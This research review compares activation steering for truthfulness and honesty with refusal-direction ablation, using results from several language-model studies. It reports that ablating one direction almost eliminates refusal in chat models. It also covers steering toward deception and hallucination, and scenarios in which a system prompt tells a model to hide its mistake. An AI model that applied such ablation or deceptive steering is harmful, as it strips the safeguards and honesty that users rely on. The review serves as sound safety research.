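True*Info multiplies each answer's truthfulness and informativeness scores, then averages the products. Multiplying the average scores instead can give a very different result. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 gave true answers 58.1% of the time and informative answers 63.3% of the time, which multiply to 36.8%. Only 21.4% of its answers were both, because many of the true ones were uninformative. The human participant's answers were both true and informative 87% of the time.

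Most researchers score answers with GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on human ratings. It matched human judgments of truth about 90–96% of the time, but only 80% on long answers. It tends to mark carefully qualified answers as false, and its companion model for informativeness is biased toward long answers. Those biases could distort a comparison if steering changed the length or style of the answers. Li and colleagues rated LLaMA-7B's answers themselves without knowing which ones came from the steered model. Compared with their ratings, GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but they saw no sign that it was biased toward either the steered or the unsteered model.

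### From probes to a shift in 48 attention heads

Inference-time intervention has six steps:

1. Split TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs, each consisting of a question and one possible answer with a true or false label.
2. Run the model on every pair and record the output of each attention head at the last token.
3. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true pairs from false ones, using four fifths of the data, and check its accuracy on the rest.
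4. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
5. For each of these heads, compute the difference-in-means direction from false pairs to true ones. Also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.
6. While the model writes its answer, shift the output x of each chosen head at every new token.

The shift is

x' = x + α·σ·θ

where θ is the head's truthful direction and α is the strength. If σ is 0.2 in one head and 0.5 in another, a strength of 15 moves the first by 3 and the second by 7.5.

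In LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, many probes did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3% of the time. Li and colleagues chose to shift K = 48 heads by α = 15 standard deviations. This edits fewer than 5% of the heads but takes each one far outside its normal range along the steering direction. The shifts in a layer add up to one constant vector, so a developer can also write them into the model's weights and run the model without extra computation.

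The researchers were motivated by a 40% gap between how accurately the probes recognized true answers and how often the model produced them. They describe this as a gap between what the model knows and what it tells. Part of the gap arises because a probe can be right half the time by guessing, while a model writing its own answer has no such baseline.

### Gains and costs in three models

The first three columns of the table are percentages. Dividing True*Info by the truthfulness score gives the implied informativeness. The last two columns measure how much the intervention disturbs the model on ordinary web text.

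| | True*Info | True | Implied informativeness | Cross-entropy loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 2.16 | 0 |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 36.1 | 47.1 | 77 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | – | – |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompt and steered | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99 | 2.56 | 0 |
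| Alpaca, steered | 65.1 | 66.6 | 98 | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 93 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Vicuna, steered | 74.0 | 88.6 | 84 | 3.36 | 1.41 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups trained to follow instructions. Steering doubled Alpaca's score with almost no loss of informativeness. Vicuna reached the highest truthfulness, 88.6%, but its implied informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. As a result, its True*Info rose by 22.5 points while its truthfulness rose by 33. The human participant gave true and informative answers to 87% of the questions. If that is the best possible score, steering closed 23% of the gap in LLaMA-7B, 60% in Alpaca and 63% in Vicuna. The LLaMA-7B figure may be lower partly because Li and colleagues used only 5% of the questions to find its directions, compared with half of them at a time for the other two models.

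The intervention made general text prediction substantially worse. The increase in loss corresponds to a 38% increase in perplexity for LLaMA-7B, 43% for Alpaca and 108% for Vicuna. Models that ended up more truthful also had higher KL divergence.

Few-shot prompting, which puts some of the benchmark's questions in the prompt with good answers, beat steering on LLaMA-7B by 6 points. Adding steering to the few-shot prompt raised the score by only another 1.9 points. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that have seen none of its questions, and they suspected that few-shot results would overstate truthfulness in real use. The same concern applies to inference-time intervention, because its directions come from other questions in the benchmark.

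Li and colleagues also compared several directions, each at its own best steering strength. These figures come from the setup that used half the questions at a time.

| Direction in LLaMA-7B | Strength | True*Info | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Found from unlabeled pairs of answers | 5 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Weights of the probe | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
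| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

Steering along the difference in means worked better than steering along the probe's weights and tolerated a larger shift, which fits EleutherAI's argument for preferring it. The random direction did almost nothing, so shifting activations by that many standard deviations in an arbitrary direction does not make LLaMA-7B more truthful. But the random direction also disturbed the model's predictions less than a tenth as much as the truthful direction did. A fairer comparison would scale the random direction up to a KL divergence of 0.27, the kind of control Luo and colleagues recommend.

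The choice of where to intervene also affected the results, and the more damaging edit had the higher truthfulness score. Selecting individual activation values across all heads, instead of whole heads, raised truthfulness to 55.3%, compared with 45.1% for the usual method. However, True*Info was lower (39.2% against 42.3%), the loss nearly doubled to 4.01, and the KL divergence reached 1.95.

### More strength, more "no comment"

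As strength increases, True*Info rises, peaks and then falls. Li and colleagues found this on LLaMA-7B by varying both α and K and averaging over five random splits of the data. In a separate experiment, the model became more truthful at higher strength and also replied "I have no comment" more often.

True*Info peaks at the strength where further gains in truthfulness no longer make up for the loss of informativeness. For example, if a small increase in strength raises truthfulness from 60% to 66% but lowers informativeness from 95% to 85%, the product falls from 57.0% to 56.1%. The location of the peak therefore depends on weighting truthfulness and informativeness equally. A company building a medical assistant might accept less informative answers in exchange for fewer false statements, and Li and colleagues recommend that users set the strength to suit their needs.

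The evasiveness may come partly from the training data. TruthfulQA lists "I have no comment" as the best answer to some questions, so the average over true answers includes non-answers. A direction built from that average presumably points partly toward declining to answer. Building the direction only from informative true answers would test this.

### Evidence against simple damage

Li and colleagues applied the directions and strengths they had found on TruthfulQA to LLaMA-7B and ran it on three other tests without further tuning. If steering had merely broken the model, it would do worse on them too.

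| Test | Untouched | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| Natural Questions, real search queries | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 89.6% | 91.1% |

For the last two tests, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question, and the model scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, so the gain on Natural Questions only moved the model from just below chance to just above it. Still, all three scores rose, and so did the loss on web text. One explanation is that LLaMA-7B is a raw text predictor, and steering made it behave more like a question-answering system, which helps on exams and hurts on web pages. The researchers suggest something similar for MMLU, whose format resembles TruthfulQA's. All these tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they could miss damage to the model's writing.

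Steering raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA only from 25.7% to 25.9%, while its written answers improved by 13 points. A model scores a point in the multiple-choice version if it gives the true answer a higher probability than every false one. With directions from half the questions and a strength of 20, accuracy rose to 28.8%, and it rose by 4.1 points in Alpaca and 5.6 in Vicuna, but the gains in written answers were several times larger. Steering may mainly have made the model more inclined to contradict a premise or decline to answer, and only slightly changed which answers it finds likely. Multiple choice is also a strict measure, since the score doesn't change when a true answer moves from fifth most likely to second. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models, raises this strictness as a concern about TruthfulQA, along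 with reference answers that are wrong or out of date.

### Shortcuts in the benchmark

Some of TruthfulQA's true answers can be recognized without seeing the question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used the newer version of the test, which pairs one true and one false answer for each of 790 questions. They gave a simple classifier six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its tokens, and how varied its vocabulary is. Without the question, the classifier separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% when they left out the number of negations. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often appropriate here, since the honest response to a question about a myth is often "No".

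They then checked whether these features mislead more capable classifiers. They trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using TruthfulQA answers, and tested them on 131 new pairs that reversed the usual pattern: the false answer opened with a negation, hedged and ran longer, while the true one was a bare statement. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time, far below chance. Training it on TruthfulQA without the 314 pairs that contributed most to the pattern raised this to 45.0%. Removing these pairs produced statistically significant improvements in five of the nine classifiers. On naturally written questions, the choice of training data made no reliable difference.

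This matters for steering because Li and colleagues used linear probes to choose attention heads and labeled TruthfulQA answers to find the directions. The truthful direction could therefore point partly toward negation and hedging. These habits wouldn't hurt on TruthfulQA, where most questions invite a false belief, but they would hurt on questions where the popular belief is correct. The gains on MMLU and TriviaQA suggest that the direction does more than make the model deny claims. A direct test would be to steer the model on Lin and colleagues' control questions, which are plain trivia questions made by changing one to three words of the originals.

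The multiple-choice format had other shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues report that Turner and Kurzeja beat the original version in 2025 by looking for the odd one out among the answers. TruthfulQA's creators responded with the two-answer version, but Chandak and others then trained a small model that got 83% on it without seeing the questions. Li and colleagues' 2023 multiple-choice figures come from the original version.

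Newer models may also have been trained on the test questions. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found 47% of TruthfulQA online and report that such questions tend to inflate accuracy. This affects comparisons between models more than comparisons of one model with and without steering, but steering can improve little in a model that has memorized the answers. In checks by Lin and colleagues, two outside researchers disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues think haste explains part of this. TruthfulQA covers only short answers to general-knowledge questions, and Lin and colleagues warn against using even a perfect score to infer truthfulness in specialized fields or long conversations.

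### Honesty steering in newer models

More recent work often targets honesty, meaning whether a model says what it believes, rather than whether its statements are true. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering for honesty on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. In each of their 112 test scenarios, a system prompt tells the model that it made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructs it to deflect questions about the mistake. An affected user then asks what happened. Steering is meant to make the model admit the mistake anyway.

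A judge model, GPT-oss-120B, scored honesty and coherence separately from 0 to 100. Not answering scores much lower here than on TruthfulQA, because the judge's rubric gives non-committal avoidance 45 to 59 and only full disclosure 90 or above.

Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of steering with one honesty direction. The first adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only the tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a classifier's boundary between honest and dishonest activations. The target method moves those tokens to a fixed point among the honest activations, and the mirror method reflects them across the boundary, or moves them further at higher strengths. For example, if the boundary lies at 2 along the honesty direction and the target at 5, a token at 1 moves to 5 under the target method and to 3 under a plain reflection. A token at 3 doesn't move under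 either method.

The table shows the results for Llama. The honesty and coherence columns come from the scenarios with the dishonest prompt. MASK is a separate benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 94 | 82.2% | 53.6% |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 77.1% |
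| Target method | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 81.2% |
| Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 75.5% |

With an honest system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence. Two methods recovered about three quarters of the honesty lost to the dishonest prompt, and the mirror method recovered 55%. Coherence fell by only 5 to 7 points, but two methods lowered MMLU scores by 13 and 16 points. The mirror method looks best on balance, since it achieved about four fifths of the target method's gain on MASK with a fifth of that method's loss on MMLU.

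On Llama, the target method steered exam questions because their activations fall near the honesty boundary or on its dishonest side. It should have left ordinary questions alone, since it doesn't steer tokens whose activations look honest. On Qwen, the same method raised honesty from 31 to 66 with a coherence of 92, and MMLU fell by only about 0.6 points. Fixed addition raised honesty to 80 on Qwen, with a coherence of 93. In longer conversations, fixed addition produced the most repetitive text on Llama, while the mirror method produced about as little repetition as the unsteered model with an honest prompt.

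These scores are hard to compare with earlier ones for two reasons. First, Herbster and colleagues apparently chose the layers and strengths from sweeps over the same test scenarios, requiring coherence of at least 90% of the honest baseline, so the honesty scores are probably a little optimistic. In five of the six combinations of model and method, the strength they chose for honesty was the highest they tried, so their sweeps may have stopped before the peak of the inverted U. Second, much of the gain came from steering the model while it read the prompt. When they steered only the tokens of the reply, honesty on Llama reached just 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the dishonest instruction before the model begins to answer. Counteracting an instruction to lie may well be easier than making a model more truthful than it is by default.

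The MASK results are better evidence of a general effect, because the direction came from unrelated scenarios and scores rose on both models. Qwen's score rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. The researchers also steered Llama after training it on risky financial advice, which had made it misbehave broadly. The target method raised its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%. However, its overall rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2%, so honesty steering did not fully repair its behavior.

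Another test used the game Among Us, in which a few impostors must deceive the other players. When only the impostors were steered toward honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably harms ability. But the target method had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so impostors steered with it may simply have played worse, which makes the mirror method's result more convincing.

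Rowan Wang and others at Anthropic had earlier found that steering elicits honesty only weakly and that fine-tuning works better. Herbster and colleagues report that this earlier work cut dishonesty on MASK by 15%, while theirs cut it by 60%. They attribute most of the difference to better training examples and a search over layers.

The trade-off between effect and side effects has therefore shrunk for honesty in some models, most clearly in Qwen, where the target method barely lowered the MMLU score. It remains large for some methods on Llama. Herbster and colleagues' tests can't show whether the trade-off between truth and informativeness has shrunk, because their honesty score already penalizes silence. Running the mirror method on TruthfulQA and reporting truthfulness and informativeness separately would allow a direct comparison with Vicuna's fall from 93% to 84%.

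## Why removing refusal looks cleaner than increasing truthfulness

Ablating one direction nearly ended refusal in 13 chat models with few side effects. Truthfulness steering raised True*Info by 13 to 33 points but made the models clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The two studies also differ in method, models and scoring. Arditi and colleagues ablated a direction in chat models and searched the replies for refusal phrases. Li and colleagues added vectors to attention heads in one base model and two chat models, and scored the answers for truth and informativeness. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

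### The two results on common scales

The table converts the published scores to the same three measures. The best possible result is 0% for the refusal and safety scores, which ablation should lower, and 100% for the truthfulness scores.

| Result | Before and after | Percentage points | Headroom fraction | Log-odds effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, refusal phrases | 95% to 1% | 94 | 99% | 7.5 |
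| Llama-3 8B, safety score | 97% to 15% | 82 | 85% | 5.2 |
| Alpaca, True*Info | 32.5% to 65.1% | 32.6 | 48% | 1.4 |
| Vicuna, True*Info | 51.5% to 74.0% | 22.5 | 46% | 1.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, True*Info | 30.5% to 43.5% | 13.0 | 19% | 0.6 |

In the top row, the odds of a refusal phrase fall from 19:1 to 1:99, which lowers the log-odds by 7.5, from 2.94 to −4.60. Alpaca's odds rise from 0.48 to 1.87, which raises the log-odds by 1.4, from −0.73 to 0.62.

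Refusal leads on every scale, but by very different margins. Its result is twice Alpaca's in headroom and more than five times Alpaca's in log-odds. Refusal's log-odds figure of 7.5 is the least reliable number in the table because it depends on one remaining refusal in 100 requests. With three remaining refusals it would be 6.4, and with none it would be infinite. The log-odds for True*Info are also approximate, since that score is an average of products rather than a simple count.

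Most of the damage figures do not allow a comparison of this kind:

- **KL divergence.** Arditi and colleagues measured it on the first token of replies to harmless instructions and discarded any direction that reached 0.1. Li and colleagues measured it on web text, with no such cap, and got 0.40 to 1.41.
- **TruthfulQA.** The test measures the target effect in one study and a side effect in the other.
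- **MMLU.** Both studies ran it, but LLaMA-7B's gain probably came from a shift toward answering questions, which a chat model already does.

The rise in loss on general text comes closest to a shared measure. Ablating refusal raised loss by 0.014 in Llama-3 8B, while steering for truthfulness raised it by 0.32 in LLaMA-7B, 0.36 in Alpaca and 0.73 in Vicuna. The models and text collections differ, but those differences probably can't explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

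### Different yardsticks

Unlike True*Info, the search for refusal phrases counts useless replies as successes. Its natural counterpart is Li and colleagues' truthfulness score alone, which also counts unhelpful answers. On that score Vicuna goes from 55.6% to 88.6%, which is 74% of the headroom and a log-odds effect of 1.8.

The stricter safety score for refusal changes by 85% of its headroom, and the looser truthfulness score for Vicuna rises by 74%, a difference of only 11 points. The gap in log-odds is still large, at 5.2 for refusal and 1.8 for truthfulness. Using Vicuna also makes truthfulness steering look better, since the same score rises by only 26% of the headroom in LLaMA-7B.

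The choice of test questions also widens the gap. Arditi and colleagues used requests that the models almost always refused, and they built the direction from requests of the same kind. Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA to elicit false answers from models, starting from questions that GPT-3 got wrong.

### Ablation or addition

Subtracting the refusal vector removed refusals as effectively as ablation did, so ablation can't be the reason for the large effect. Ablation does explain some of the low damage. In Llama-3 8B, subtraction raised the loss on web text by 0.121, nearly nine times as much as ablation. That is still well under half of the 0.32 increase from truthfulness steering in LLaMA-7B.

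Raj steered against both refusal and hallucination using only addition, with the same frontier method and the same 3-point limit on capability loss. A judge model that was not told the condition scored written replies for the behavior from 0 to 4. The replies came from four models, each given 24 prompts per behavior.

| Behavior | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
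| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Refusal fell only 14% of the way to zero here, compared with 99% in the ablation study. It also fell slightly when Raj steered toward refusal, so part of the drop may come from disturbing the model at all. Hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered. Under the shared protocol, steering still worked better on refusal than on hallucination, but it worked best on sycophancy, which fell 41% of the way to zero.

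Steering away from refusal wasn't clean in this study. It was one of the two settings that made some Llama 3.1 replies run on without ending, and Raj left those prompts out of the scores. Some of the replies that finished both refused and complied. When asked how to avoid paying taxes, the steered model said it couldn't provide that information and then listed ways to reduce a tax bill.

Raj's setup differed from the original work in ways that would weaken refusal steering. Raj built the vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers instead of harmful and harmless requests, steered only while the model wrote its reply, and capped the strength through the capability limit. The results show how much the apparent ease of removing refusal depends on the method, but they don't show that addition is a poor way to remove it, a claim that Arditi and colleagues' own subtraction result contradicts.

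The hallucination vectors did have some effect when the answer options were fixed. On 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions, steering away from hallucination raised the average probability of the truthful option by 9.2 points in Llama 2, 5.1 in Mistral and 4.2 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5 it fell by 1.8 points, which is within the noise.

### Directions selected for low damage

A damage filter only removes candidates, so it can make an edit look cleaner but not stronger. Arditi and colleagues' 0.1 limit on KL divergence may therefore explain some of the difference in side effects, but none of the difference in target effect. Their search does help the target effect, because they tried every layer and several token positions and kept the direction that worked best.

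Siu and colleagues found larger side effects without such a limit, which suggests that the filter matters a good deal. Yamaguchi and colleagues also set no limit, and their reasoning models lost more ability too, though on harder tests.

Li and colleagues chose attention heads by probe accuracy, which doesn't account for damage. Their results don't show how truthfulness steering would look after a search as strict as the one used for refusal. Herbster and colleagues' mirror method kept most of the honesty gain on MASK and lost a fraction as much MMLU accuracy, which suggests that truthfulness steering could be made cleaner.

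### Chat models and base models

Unlike every model in the refusal study, LLaMA-7B was not trained to follow instructions. Instruction training seems to matter for truthfulness, since steering closed 19% of the headroom in LLaMA-7B but 48% in Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B after that training. The amount of data used to find the directions doesn't explain the difference, because LLaMA-7B scored 42.3% with directions from half of the questions and 43.5% with directions from 5%.

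*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested refusal and truthfulness directions on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model had only learned to predict text. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model had also learned to imitate example replies. The Instruct model had gone through its developer's full training after the base stage.

The refusal experiments ablated the best direction found in each model and searched for refusal phrases in replies to 100 harmful requests. The truthfulness experiments gave the model four labeled examples, then a statement such as "The city of Paris is in China", and read the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. They then added or subtracted a truth direction to reverse the verdict, and measured the share of the possible change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If that difference averages −0.8 on false statements and steering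 raises it to 0.6, the effect is 1.4 out of a possible 1.8, or 78%.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals before and after ablation | Share of refusals removed | Effect on true/false verdicts, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% to 17% | 19% | 61–83% |
| SFT | 99% to 79% | 20% | 64–91% |
| Instruct | 98% to 1% | 99% | 62–88% |

The truth direction worked about equally well in all three models. The base model's truth direction reversed the Instruct model's verdicts as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. Refusal directions mostly did not carry over. Ablating the base model's refusal direction left the Instruct model refusing 95% of harmful requests, and the same test in Gemma 2 9B left refusals at 87%. In the tiny Qwen 1.5 0.5B, however, ablating the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%.

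The SFT row is the most surprising. That model refused as often as the Instruct model, yet ablation removed only a fifth of its refusals, about the same headroom fraction as truthfulness steering in LLaMA-7B. The direction does affect refusal, since ablating it from the Instruct model cut refusals from 98% to 36%. The SFT model may have other routes to refusal that one direction doesn't cover. How easily refusal can be removed may therefore depend on how a developer trained the model, not just on whether it had training after the base stage.

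This result comes from one SFT model, trained by a different group and on different data than the Instruct model. Du and colleagues scored refusals by stock phrases alone and didn't measure damage from any of the edits. The result is still evidence against assuming that refusal can always be removed cleanly.

### A choice or a fact

Another explanation is that a model can always answer once it stops refusing, but to become more truthful it needs a true answer to replace the false one.

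Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used one protocol to test both behaviors on Qwen3-1.7B. The refusals are admissions of ignorance, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023...", rather than responses to harmful requests. Kazei gave the model 784 factual questions generated by Google's Gemini. Qwen answered 30% correctly, refused 19% and gave confident wrong answers to the rest. All the refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended.

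Kazei then trained a probe to separate refusals from wrong answers and added the probe's direction to the activations once, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model generated its first word. Steering strength is measured relative to the typical length of the activations at that point. The table shows results for 30 questions that the model had refused.

| Strength along the refusal direction | Still refused | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
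|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| −1.2 | 5 | 23 | 2 |

At a strength of −1.2, the edit succeeded on 25 of 30 questions if success means the model no longer refuses, but on only 2 of 30 if it means a correct answer. The choice of success measure and the need for knowledge partly overlap as explanations here, because a model can stop refusing without knowing the answer. At −0.3, random vectors of equal length left 29 or 30 refusals unchanged. At −1.2, one of the three random vectors turned 16 refusals into wrong answers, so the result at −0.3 is better evidence that the direction matters. At both strengths, the model still correctly answered at least 28 of the 30 questions it had originally gotten right.

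Steering in the opposite direction on 30 wrong answers made the model open with refusal words 97% to 100% of the time, but only about 30% of the replies were refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the reply to start with "As", without steering, produced refusals 37% of the time. The direction seems to determine the first word, and ordinary text prediction seems to produce the rest.

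Kazei repeated the procedure with a direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. At the strongest setting, about 17% of wrong answers became correct whether the steering was toward correctness or away from it, so the direction had no effect of its own. Most of the changes came from a few questions that the model had nearly answered correctly without steering.

That null result is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. Kazei steered along the refusal direction just before the output, where the change acts almost directly on the next word, but along the correctness direction ten layers earlier. More importantly, Qwen3-1.7B may hardly represent correctness. Its correctness probe scored only 2.4 points higher than a classifier that saw only features of the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was about 25 points on a set of trivia questions. That model is a much better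 place to look for a working correctness direction, but Kazei ran the steering test only on Qwen.

Removing refusal was also harder in the two other models Kazei tested. In Gemma 2 2B, pushes no longer than the activations left 26 to 30 of 30 refusals in place. In Llama 3.2 3B, a push about eight times as long as the activations reduced refusals only from 15 of 15 to 12 of 15. A single push at one token doesn't always make a model stop refusing, even though the model is always able to.

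Bas and Novak found a similar split between dispositions and knowledge across 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering slightly beat prompting for misaligned behaviors such as deception (71.3 against 69.4 on a 100-point scale). It did far worse than prompting at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1), which requires biographical facts. Steering toward hallucination also beat prompting by more than 60 points, so making a model less truthful is easy. The true/false verdicts in Du and colleagues' study fit this pattern, since reversing a verdict takes no knowledge and steering did it about as well as ablation removes refusals, as measured by the safety score.

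Steering can't supply facts that a model lacks, so the model's knowledge also limits how much steering can raise its truthfulness. The 48% for Alpaca assumes that the best possible score is 100%. If Alpaca knew the answers to only 71% of the questions, the same gain would close 85% of the gap, matching the safety score for refusal. Missing knowledge can't fully explain LLaMA-7B's result. For steering to have closed 85% of its gap, its best possible score would have to be about 46%, but a few-shot prompt reached 49.5%. Steering therefore closed at most 68% of the gap, so some of the shortfall must come from the steering itself.

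### Other trained behaviors

The refusal result worries people partly because developers train many other behaviors into models, such as admitting mistakes or accepting correction. It could mean that all of these are as fragile as refusal. The ablation worked in 13 models from five families, and anyone with the weights can run it. Sycophancy, a similar habit though not a safety behavior, also changed a lot under Raj's capability limit.

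The other explanation is that refusal is unusually easy to remove. It is close to a yes-or-no decision that the model makes in its first few words, and the alternative is to do what the user asked, which most of its training rewards. Even so, ablation left most refusals in place in the SFT model, and in the work on several kinds of refusal, it also did not remove them when the model was instructed to refuse everything. A behavior without one decision point, such as checking the steps of a calculation, might have no single direction to remove.

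The gap between refusal and truthfulness can't settle this, because it compares removing one behavior with improving another. Even if it is hard to make a model more truthful, it may not be hard to make it less truthful. An edit can destroy truthfulness by making the model write any false answer, and the experiments on hallucination and true/false verdicts suggest that this is easy. The relevant comparison for other trained behaviors is between removing refusal and removing honesty, with the same limit on damage. I expect the easiest behaviors to remove are those whose absence leaves the model doing something it already does well, but this is a guess from a few cases.

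### A fair test

A fair comparison would use the same models, the same search and the same scoring for both behaviors:

1. Take a base model, an SFT model and a final chat model from one developer's training run, so that the stages differ only in training.
2. Set four goals for each model: less refusal, more refusal, more truthful answers and fewer truthful answers. Search the same layers and positions for each goal, with the same number of examples, and try both ablation and addition.
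3. Apply one damage limit to every candidate, measured on the same harmless chat prompts, and include a test with written reasoning such as GSM8K.
4. Score written replies, and count a success only when the reply is coherent and does what the goal requires. For less refusal, that means a useful answer to the request.
5. Before steering, find out which factual questions the model can answer at all, by sampling many answers under several prompts. Report known and unknown questions separately.
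6. Plot the whole dose-response curve, then freeze one setting and run it on new prompts beside random directions matched for KL divergence.

Each explanation for the gap predicts a different outcome.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Different yardsticks | The gap shrinks once both behaviors need a coherent, useful reply |
| Ablation against addition | Damage evens out when both use addition, while the target effects stay apart |
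| Selection for low damage | Damage evens out when both pass the same filter |
| Chat against base models | The gap changes across the three training stages |
| Choice against knowledge | Steering works nearly as well as refusal removal on known questions and hardly at all on unknown ones |

With 400 prompts for each goal and group, the standard error of a score is at most 2.5 points, far smaller than the gap between an 85% success rate and a 48% one. Step 5 is harder because a model may know an answer that none of the prompts bring out. The question would then be marked as unknown and wrongly count as evidence for the knowledge explanation.
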